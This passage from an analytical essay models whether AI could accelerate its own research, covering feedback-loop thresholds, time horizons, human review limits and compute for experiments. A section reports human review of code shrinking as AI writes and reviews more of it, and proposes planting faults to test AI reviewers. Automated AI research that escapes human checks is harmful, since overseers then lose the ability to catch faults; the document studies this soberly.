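AI labour can still pass human labour under the theorem, because overtaking requires only finite ability. But the theorem does show why generation time affects the date. In the earlier example of a hundredfold gap with λ − β at 0.5, AI researchers close the gap in 13.8 months if there is no delay. If they instead work at the pace they had at the start of each round until the next model is ready, closing the gap takes 17 months with one-month rounds and 24 months with three-month rounds.

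Speed can therefore change the growth rate of AI labour, and not only its level, by changing generation time. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely, since parts of the process will always take some time. If each round then improves ability by a constant factor, growth settles into a fast exponential. For example, if each round doubles software efficiency and takes the minimum of three months, efficiency grows 16-fold a year. With a one-month minimum, it grows about 4,000-fold.

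Faster chips shorten only the part of a round spent computing or thinking. Developers can also shorten rounds by improving software. In a hypothetical case from Forethought, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and a laboratory uses the gain to cut training runs to a third of their length and train models with ten times as much effective compute. A two-month training run would then take 20 days on the same hardware. Ord considers this kind of shortening plausible for a while, but not indefinitely.

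The length of a round also explains why writers focus on software, even though hardware research has had higher returns by one measure. Davidson estimated that each doubling of total research spending on AI chips between 2006 and 2022 halved the cost of computation about five times, an r of about 5. Forethought warns that this figure may be too high. The figure also includes spending on equipment as well as labour, so it isn't directly comparable with the software estimates. Even if it is right, a laboratory can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas it can't use better chips until factories have made them.

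### Whether progress is already accelerating

AI contributes to its own development, though Anthropic states that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it won't necessarily reach that point. It is harder to tell whether AI's contribution is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. It compares the strength of the feedback from AI improvements to further AI research with the rising difficulty of further progress. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's model, AI can pass that point before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid below 1 if something else drives it, so a faster pace doesn't prove that AI improvements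 are compounding.

The best direct measurement so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, which put AI's share of the progress at roughly 40%, or 53% at the top of the range. If progress is proportional to research labour, these are also AI's shares of the labour, s. Self-sustaining acceleration requires s > 1 / r, so r would have to be above 2.5, or above 1.9 if AI's share is 53%. Both thresholds are at or above the highest central estimate of r for the three AI fields.

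One would therefore expect a doubled pace if AI had become a large but not yet dominant part of the research workforce. The doubling could be a one-off gain from the spread of coding agents, after which progress continues at the higher pace, or an early stage of a longer acceleration. The two are harder to tell apart because Anthropic was also buying much more computing power at the time.

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete, shows an acceleration over a longer period. According to Chan and colleagues, it first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If the recent trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take a human expert several months. AI labour is very unlikely to have started the acceleration, because in January 2025 AI still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's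 approved code. AI labour may have helped to sustain the acceleration since then.

Ord raises a different problem with time horizons, which resemble the average time a machine runs before it fails. As a system's reliability on a set of tasks approaches 100%, its time horizon can rise towards infinity, even if its abilities on other work barely change. The choice of scale can also create or hide an acceleration. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

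Even if a good measure showed AI ability clearly accelerating, we couldn't tell from that how far the acceleration would go. If ability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Near the threshold, small differences in the feedback lead to very different futures, and current measures of AI ability are too rough to detect those differences.

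Chan and colleagues nevertheless think the evidence justifies urgent preparation. Their September 2026 paper has an unusually broad group of co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

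The range of co-authors shows that concern about the feedback extends well beyond companies that might profit from talk of rapid progress. The paper adds little to the evidence on r, because its central calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates and so has their weaknesses. Its claim that AI is below the threshold is easier to support than its claim that AI is getting close, because the distance to the threshold depends on r.

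Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* work at METR, and they are similarly cautious in a note about the paper (METR, 2026). They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe the paper's numerical estimates as a very loose first draft.

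Better data could narrow the range considerably. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI workers, which would improve estimates of r. Ord suggests that laboratories report their generation times for each main stage of training. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software.

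## Tasks, reliability and human review

The formula for the date of overtaking and the estimates of r both treat AI labour and human labour as interchangeable, which is true only of tasks on which AI can replace a programmer. To do that, the AI has to finish the task well enough, cost less than the programmer's pay and save more time than people spend checking its work. An agent may meet all three conditions when it fixes a known bug, but none when it has to decide what a team should build.

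### The limit set by human tasks

Suppose a project takes a programmer 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours' worth of that work at ten times the programmer's speed. AI finishes its part in 8 hours and the programmer still needs 20 hours for the rest, so the project takes 28 hours, a 3.6-fold speedup. In general,

speedup = 1 / (human share + AI share / AI speed)

where the shares are fractions of the original working time. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors.

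| Share of the work AI can do | Speedup at 10 times human speed | Speedup at 100 times human speed | Limit at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When the AI does 80% of the work, making it ten times faster raises the speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8, because the programmer's 20 hours then take up nearly the whole project. Raising the AI's share to 95% at its original speed increases the speedup more, to 6.9.

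Speed matters more than coverage when the AI's part of the project takes about as long as the human part, or longer. Doubling the AI's speed saves more time than halving the human share if

AI speed < 1 / human share

When humans do 20% of the work, halving their share helps more than doubling the AI's speed if the AI already works at more than five times human speed. For an AI at ten times human speed, doubling its speed gives an overall speedup of 4.2, while halving the human share gives 5.3. When humans do 5% of the work, the threshold rises to 20 times human speed. For the same AI, doubling its speed then gives 10.3, while halving the human share gives 8.2. Faster hardware, in the sense of serial speed, therefore helps most once AI can do nearly all of the work.

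The formula describes one project with sequential steps. A laboratory with many projects can have its programmers work on one while agents work on the others. Each project still needs 20 hours of a programmer's time, so with enough agents the staff can finish up to five times as many projects, even if the agents are no faster than people. Adding more agents or making them faster cannot raise that limit.

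Checking the AI's work adds to the human share. If the programmer spends one hour checking every ten hours' worth of AI work, the project takes 36 hours and the speedup falls to 2.8. If half of the AI's attempts also fail, the work and the checking both take twice as long, so the project takes 52 hours and the speedup falls to 1.9.

Those two changes are enough to reverse the answer about overtaking. Measured by quantity of labour, overtaking requires a speedup above 2. The same agents exceed that threshold with a speedup of 3.6 and fall just short with 1.9. If people still have to do at least half of the original work, including checking, the speedup can't exceed 2 however fast the agents are.

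### Why the human-only share has to keep shrinking

The same limit applies to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Tadepalli builds this limit into a model of research with many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can do. AI progress in the model consists of capability (the share of tasks AI can do at all) and software efficiency on those tasks.

Even with unlimited AI labour, research cannot exceed a ceiling set by the human-only tasks:

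ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. With α at 80%, the ceiling is then five times what the researchers could do alone, as in the simpler formula. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in *GATE*, which raises the ceiling to 62 times. At that value, a laboratory can make up for some of the human-only work by doing much more of the tasks AI can do.

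If α stops rising, the ceiling stays where it is. More AI labour brings research closer to the ceiling, but each addition helps less and new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. For growth to continue on fixed hardware with a fixed staff, the human-only share has to keep shrinking.

Higher capability isn't enough either, because AI then has to spread the same labour over more tasks. In the hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 programmers and agents worth another 1,500, total research can't exceed the work of 2,500 programmers. It reaches that level once AI can do 60% of the tasks, and being able to do more tasks then adds nothing until AI labour grows. If AI could do only 30% of the tasks, the laboratory would get the work of about 1,900 programmers, and tripling its AI labour would raise this only to about 2,200.

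Tadepalli's condition for self-sustaining acceleration combines the two requirements. Every doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the supply of AI labour, and it must also more than double the ceiling. In symbols,

λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

where η is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency, and μ is the percentage by which it shrinks the human-only share. The first ratio is close to the r of the software loop, applied to the cost of running models. In the second, a higher σ makes the requirement easier to meet. Doubling the ceiling takes a fall of about a quarter in the human-only share if σ is 0.61, but the share has to halve if σ is 0.

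To quantify capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He takes that length from METR's time horizons, and estimates from 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the remaining human-only work. Two doublings would raise coverage from 80% to 92% and then to 97%. The capability ratio is 3.45 and the efficiency ratio is 1.07, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition only barely does.

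When he varies the inputs over the published ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, a figure he warns is not a probability. Efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of them. His result therefore goes against the common view that human-only tasks are the main obstacle to an acceleration.

The capability estimate depends on how closely time horizons track the share of research that AI can automate. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not match those of tasks in a laboratory. If real research has a larger proportion of very long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. The human-only share never reaches zero in the model, so it can't describe full automation. The model also counts superhuman judgement about what to research only as higher efficiency.

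### Time horizons and reliability

METR gives AI models software tasks with known human completion times and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

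The second figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the model's upper limit. The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, leaves out some releases because METR has limited capacity to test them.

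A 50% success rate may be enough for some work and useless for other work, because people have to check the failed attempts too. On a 12-hour task, an agent that succeeds half the time saves a programmer nothing if each attempt takes six hours to check.

The horizon is much shorter at 80% success, though it has grown at a similar rate. Ord has suggested a simple model in which AI is equally likely to fail in each minute of human task time. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 80% success on tasks of just under four hours and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Real results needn't follow this curve, but it shows how much stricter reliability requirements can reduce the range of tasks AI can take over.

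The benchmark's tasks differ from real work in ways that favour AI. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program can score all of them, that few punish mistakes or limit resources, and that none involves working with other agents. METR acknowledged these differences in its original paper, but Witkin also argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. That claim is too strong for programming, where many tasks have automatic tests, but because of these differences, a 12-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any 12-hour job.

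Data from inside companies could address the objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR-based forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

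Tadepalli's condition could hold even if the trend were much slower. With his other inputs unchanged, the capability ratio stays above 1 as long as the time horizon doubles every 15 months or faster. Naam's evidence casts more doubt on how much work AI can take over today than on whether its coverage will keep growing.

### What programmers gain in practice

Controlled trials measure the speedup more directly. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

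METR (2026) began a follow-up trial in August 2025 that covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Taken literally, those figures are speedups of 1.2 and 1.04 times, far below the twofold speedup that AI would need to overtake human labour.

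METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks meant to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The trial therefore can't rule out a large speedup among the heaviest users, who matter most for AI laboratories.

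Company records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version.

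The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase.

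If a pull request is a fair unit of output, a 1.46-fold gain means AI added the output of a little under half a programmer for every human programmer. By that measure, AI contributed less labour than the staff, even though the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The raw 2.09-fold rise would put AI just ahead, but it includes the effects of other changes at the company. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

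Cost did not hold back the gain. Spending on the main coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, less than nine hours' pay at the illustrative wage of $100 an hour. Review was a bigger problem. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

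Data from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, show the loss between writing code and delivering software on a much larger scale. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision.

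| Measure of output | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Under the human-share formula, releases would rise by 30% if AI did 23% of the work behind each release instantly and people did the rest as before.

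Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. If the same value applied to Tadepalli's research tasks, his capability ratio would fall from 3.45 to 1.8. Adding the low-end assumption about task lengths would lower it to 0.7, and human-only tasks would stop the acceleration. The two elasticities describe different kinds of work, so this calculation tests how fragile the condition is rather than providing a new estimate of it.

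Releases aren't a perfect measure of finished work, since a release can contain one improvement or fifty. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may just need more time to find them. The data also miss most software that companies write for internal use, including the work inside AI laboratories.

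### Open-ended research

Writing and releasing software does not include the least structured part of AI development, which is deciding what to investigate and when an idea has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this part with two research questions from unpublished papers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

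The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made a forecast on this point had expected them to get stuck on errors. But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed course. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

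More speed or more copies would not have helped agents that stopped early with time and money left. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions. However, the sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred approach. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is this open-ended and how much is improving a score that a computer can check.

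Even on tasks with a clear score, AI has been cheaper than people only up to a certain budget. METR calls this budget, at which the two cost the same for an equal improvement, the "expenditure horizon". According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR measured it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed, an estimate METR regards as very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the two best improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%. Easy gains were scarce because the contestants had already made training more than 20 times faster.

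### AI that reviews AI

If human review limits the gain, AI could do the reviewing too. In the example with one hour of checking for every ten hours' worth of AI work, removing the human checks would raise the limit on the speedup from 3.6 to 5. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review has already risen from about 19% to 84%.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. These results are encouraging, but the measures are crude and can miss security flaws, failures that appear months later and code that becomes harder to maintain.

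Anthropic's recent pace is a second argument against a strict human limit. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which estimated that the company's pace of progress had about doubled, saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi takes the finding as a sign that AI could soon improve itself without people (recursive self-improvement, or RSI). But METR has little confidence in its conclusion about obstacles, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly through people working with AI, not AI working alone. Even if the pace has doubled, people could still be doing up to half of the original work.

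People now review less of the code in public projects, though it's less clear that AI has replaced their reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. For contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review. These figures don't measure how many faults human reviewers would have found.

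In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their studies. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

A company could test AI review by randomly assigning code changes to human review, AI review or both, then counting the faults that surface over the following year. It should record the human time spent on each change, including time spent supervising the AI reviewer. It should also plant known faults, including mistakes the reviewing model tends to make, to see which reviewers catch them. If AI writes 1,000 changes and 100 are faulty, a reviewer that catches 80% of the faults lets 20 through, but one that overlooks the same mistakes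 as the AI that wrote the code and catches only 30% lets 70 through.

For research, the equivalent test would give AI reviewers strong and weak unpublished papers and compare their verdicts with those of experts. If the verdicts agreed closely, AI reviewers could save much of the time people spend on checking. This would not by itself save the time people spend choosing questions and abandoning bad approaches, the tasks at which the agents in the research experiment failed. Researchers would have to repeat that experiment with newer models and many more papers to find out whether people's time on these tasks is shrinking.

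## Computing power for AI workers and for experiments

Even if AI could do every task that people now do in AI research, a laboratory would still have to test its ideas. Researchers often do this by training a model with one change, such as a new way of filtering its data, and comparing it with a model without that change. These experiments use the same stock of chips as the AI workers, so running more AI workers can leave fewer chips for experiments.

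### Dividing the compute stock

A laboratory splits its chips between serving customers, training its next model, running experiments and running AI workers. In early 2025, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gave an "extremely rough" guess of 60% for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That estimate counts any training that did not directly shape a released model as an experiment.

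AI workers have since come to use more of the chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The share may still have room to grow, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says spending on AI workers is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Once AI workers use most of the research chips, though, further growth in AI labour has to come mainly from more chips or better software.

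Inference Magazine argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments, not of researchers, holds AI laboratories back. It concludes that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of its best people. This is correct if extra thinking adds nothing. If thinking and experiments both help, the computing power each copy uses matters as well as the quality of its ideas. If the two inputs carry equal weight, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers gains from running some AI workers as long as all its research chips together could run more than 1,000 of them. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI is far above that number, though it covers only tasks that AI can already do.

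### When labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measured earlier how easily one research task can make up for another. It can also measure how easily labour can make up for experiments. If E is the quantity of experiments, L is labour and w is the weight on experiments, a standard formula for research effort is

research effort = [w × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

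When σ is 1, this becomes E^w × L^(1−w). Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if AI does all the research labour, the amount of that labour rises tenfold, and labour and experiments start with equal weight. In one column, experiments stay fixed. In the next, the laboratory runs the extra AI workers by raising AI labour's share of its research chips from 5% to 50%, which cuts the share for experiments from 95% to 50%.

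| How labour and experiments combine | Effort with experiments fixed | Effort with experiments cut | Limit with unlimited labour and fixed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitution (σ infinite) | 5.5 | 5.3 | none |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | none |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Strict complements (σ = 0), too few experiments already | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With full substitution, research effort is the average of the two inputs, so ten units of labour and one of experiments give 5.5. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, effort is the square root of their product, or 3.2. With strict complements, effort equals the scarcer input, or 1, because the new workers have no spare computing power to test their ideas. Taking chips from experiments to run these workers would cut research effort by almost half.

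A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine, guessed that the programme would move "maybe five times faster" with ten times the computing power. If σ is 1 and there is no penalty for working in parallel, this implies a weight of 0.7 on computing power and 0.3 on labour, so ten times the labour would only double the pace. This is one person's offhand guess from before coding agents were widely used, but it suggests that equal weights may overstate labour's contribution.

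Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects the software feedback loop when hardware is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1, the usual threshold. If σ is 1, r has to be larger because only labour is growing. With equal weights on labour and computing power, r must exceed 2, which is more than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. With a labour weight of 0.3, it must exceed 3.3. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a limit. Growth could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

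If labour easily replaces experiments, growth in AI labour can sustain progress by itself. If it doesn't, the rate of progress depends on growth in the compute stock. For example, if labour and experiments are strict complements, λ and β are both 1, and experiments keep a constant share of a stock growing 2.3-fold a year, software efficiency also grows 2.3-fold a year. AI labour, which is computing power multiplied by efficiency, then grows 5.3-fold a year and closes a hundredfold gap with a fixed human workforce in 2.8 years. If the stock stopped growing, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year, and closing the gap would take about 120 years. In this case, the date when AI labour overtakes human labour depends on hardware through the number of chips, even if the serial speed of each AI worker never changes.

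### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how laboratories reacted to changing prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, and a laboratory responds by using four times as much computing power per employee, σ is 2. If it doesn't change the ratio at all, σ is 0. In symbols,

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

where K is computing power for research and H is the number of staff. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year.

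One version of the calculation treats raw computing power as the input that combines with labour. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research computing power divided by the computing power of the company's training runs. This second version assumes that larger models need larger tests.

| Data used | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
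| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimates point in opposite directions. With raw computing power, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments, they are close to strict complements. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

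The results differ because a unit of computing power became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. If computing power halves in price but a frontier model needs four times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs twice as much. Over the period, laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. If the relevant input is a unit of computing power, laboratories spent more on it as its price fell, which implies that they were substituting it for labour. If the input is instead a frontier experiment, they spent more despite its rising price, which implies that they couldn't do without it.

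Whitfill and Wu note that the raw-compute version has better data. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it enormously. They say the results were qualitatively similar in every check they tried. This overstates how well the raw-compute version held up, because 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of 1, although 0.89 is close enough to 1 that the gap between them could be due to chance.

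The near-frontier version has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they used one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. The one-third ratio is also uncertain for OpenAI in 2024, since Epoch AI's estimate for that year implies that the company used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs. Different definitions of research may explain some of that gap.

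A constant number of experiments is also hard to reconcile with the history of software progress. If near-frontier experiments were the scarce input and their number never rose, research effort would have stayed flat, and progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the historical pace as smooth and steady. Either laboratories ran more useful experiments over time, or labour partly made up for the shortage of experiments.

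Whitfill and Wu also note that their staff numbers mix researchers with people in operations, that some wages come from job advertisements, and that they treat all labour as equal in quality. Something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, may also have raised both wages and computing budgets. When they tried to correct for this using local wage levels, the estimates barely changed.

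Both economists are also among the nine who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues similarly describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. Tadepalli notes that experiments could be a strong complement to labour but leaves them out of his model. A shortage of experiments could therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration even if his conditions for it were met.

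Direct tests would be more informative than another analysis of old budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing power, and suggests using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. An even cheaper test would be for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. With σ at 1 and equal weights, doubling the researchers alone would give 1.4 times the research effort. If managers expected almost no gain from more researchers but a large gain from doubling both, that would suggest researchers and computing power are complements.

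### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured how much computing power this skill could save. They built eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist attacks. On each task, the model under test proposed experiments in words and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The coding agent was the same in every attempt, so differences in results came mainly from the choice and interpretation of experiments. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation.

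Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computation a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching the expert's level 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

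A 2.3-fold gain equals a year's growth in the stock of Nvidia's AI chips. If researchers and computing power are strict complements, ten times as many researchers of the old quality would add nothing on the same chips, but researchers who get 2.3 times as much from each experiment would raise research effort 2.3-fold. Among leading models, the efficiency figure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

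A whole laboratory may gain less. The tasks fit on a single chip, and most have a clear score that takes under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The comparison with the experts was also unfair to the models, because the experts had seen the scoring method. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating.

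The models also made mistakes that would waste a lot of computing power at a larger scale. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component, but neither did any of the human submissions.

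Another way to run fewer experiments is to predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 completed experiments. The best forecasts closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. A laboratory could then skip many routine tests, but surprising results, which are often the most valuable, would be the hardest to predict.

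*PrimeScientist* (2026) gives a smaller example of planning replacing trial and error. On six research tasks with a fixed budget of a million tokens each, an AI system that spent part of its budget on planning achieved comparable or better results than another system, with 112 research attempts instead of 158. The budget covered the tokens for planning and coding, so the comparison doesn't show how much computing power for experiments the planning would save.

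### Smaller experiments and smarter researchers

A laboratory can also make its experiments smaller. If a test at one-thousandth of the frontier scale reliably predicts full-scale results, the computing power for one full-size run is enough for 1,000 tests. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and point out that it changes the condition for an explosion only if it keeps rising. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and computing power for research stays fixed, a laboratory that could run 1,000 such tests can run only 222 after one year and 49 after two, unless researchers learn to extrapolate from still smaller ones.

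Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI could help them find better methods. But some improvements appear only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate that methods for initial training improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A laboratory that tested only small models would presumably miss some of the extra improvement at the frontier.

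Better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed both to train and to run a model of a given ability, the same chips can support twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many AI workers. Both inputs then rise together, so research effort grows even if they are strict complements. The usual threshold of r above 1 applies. A laboratory loses this advantage if it uses all the freed computing power to train a more capable model and then has to test every new idea at that model's scale.

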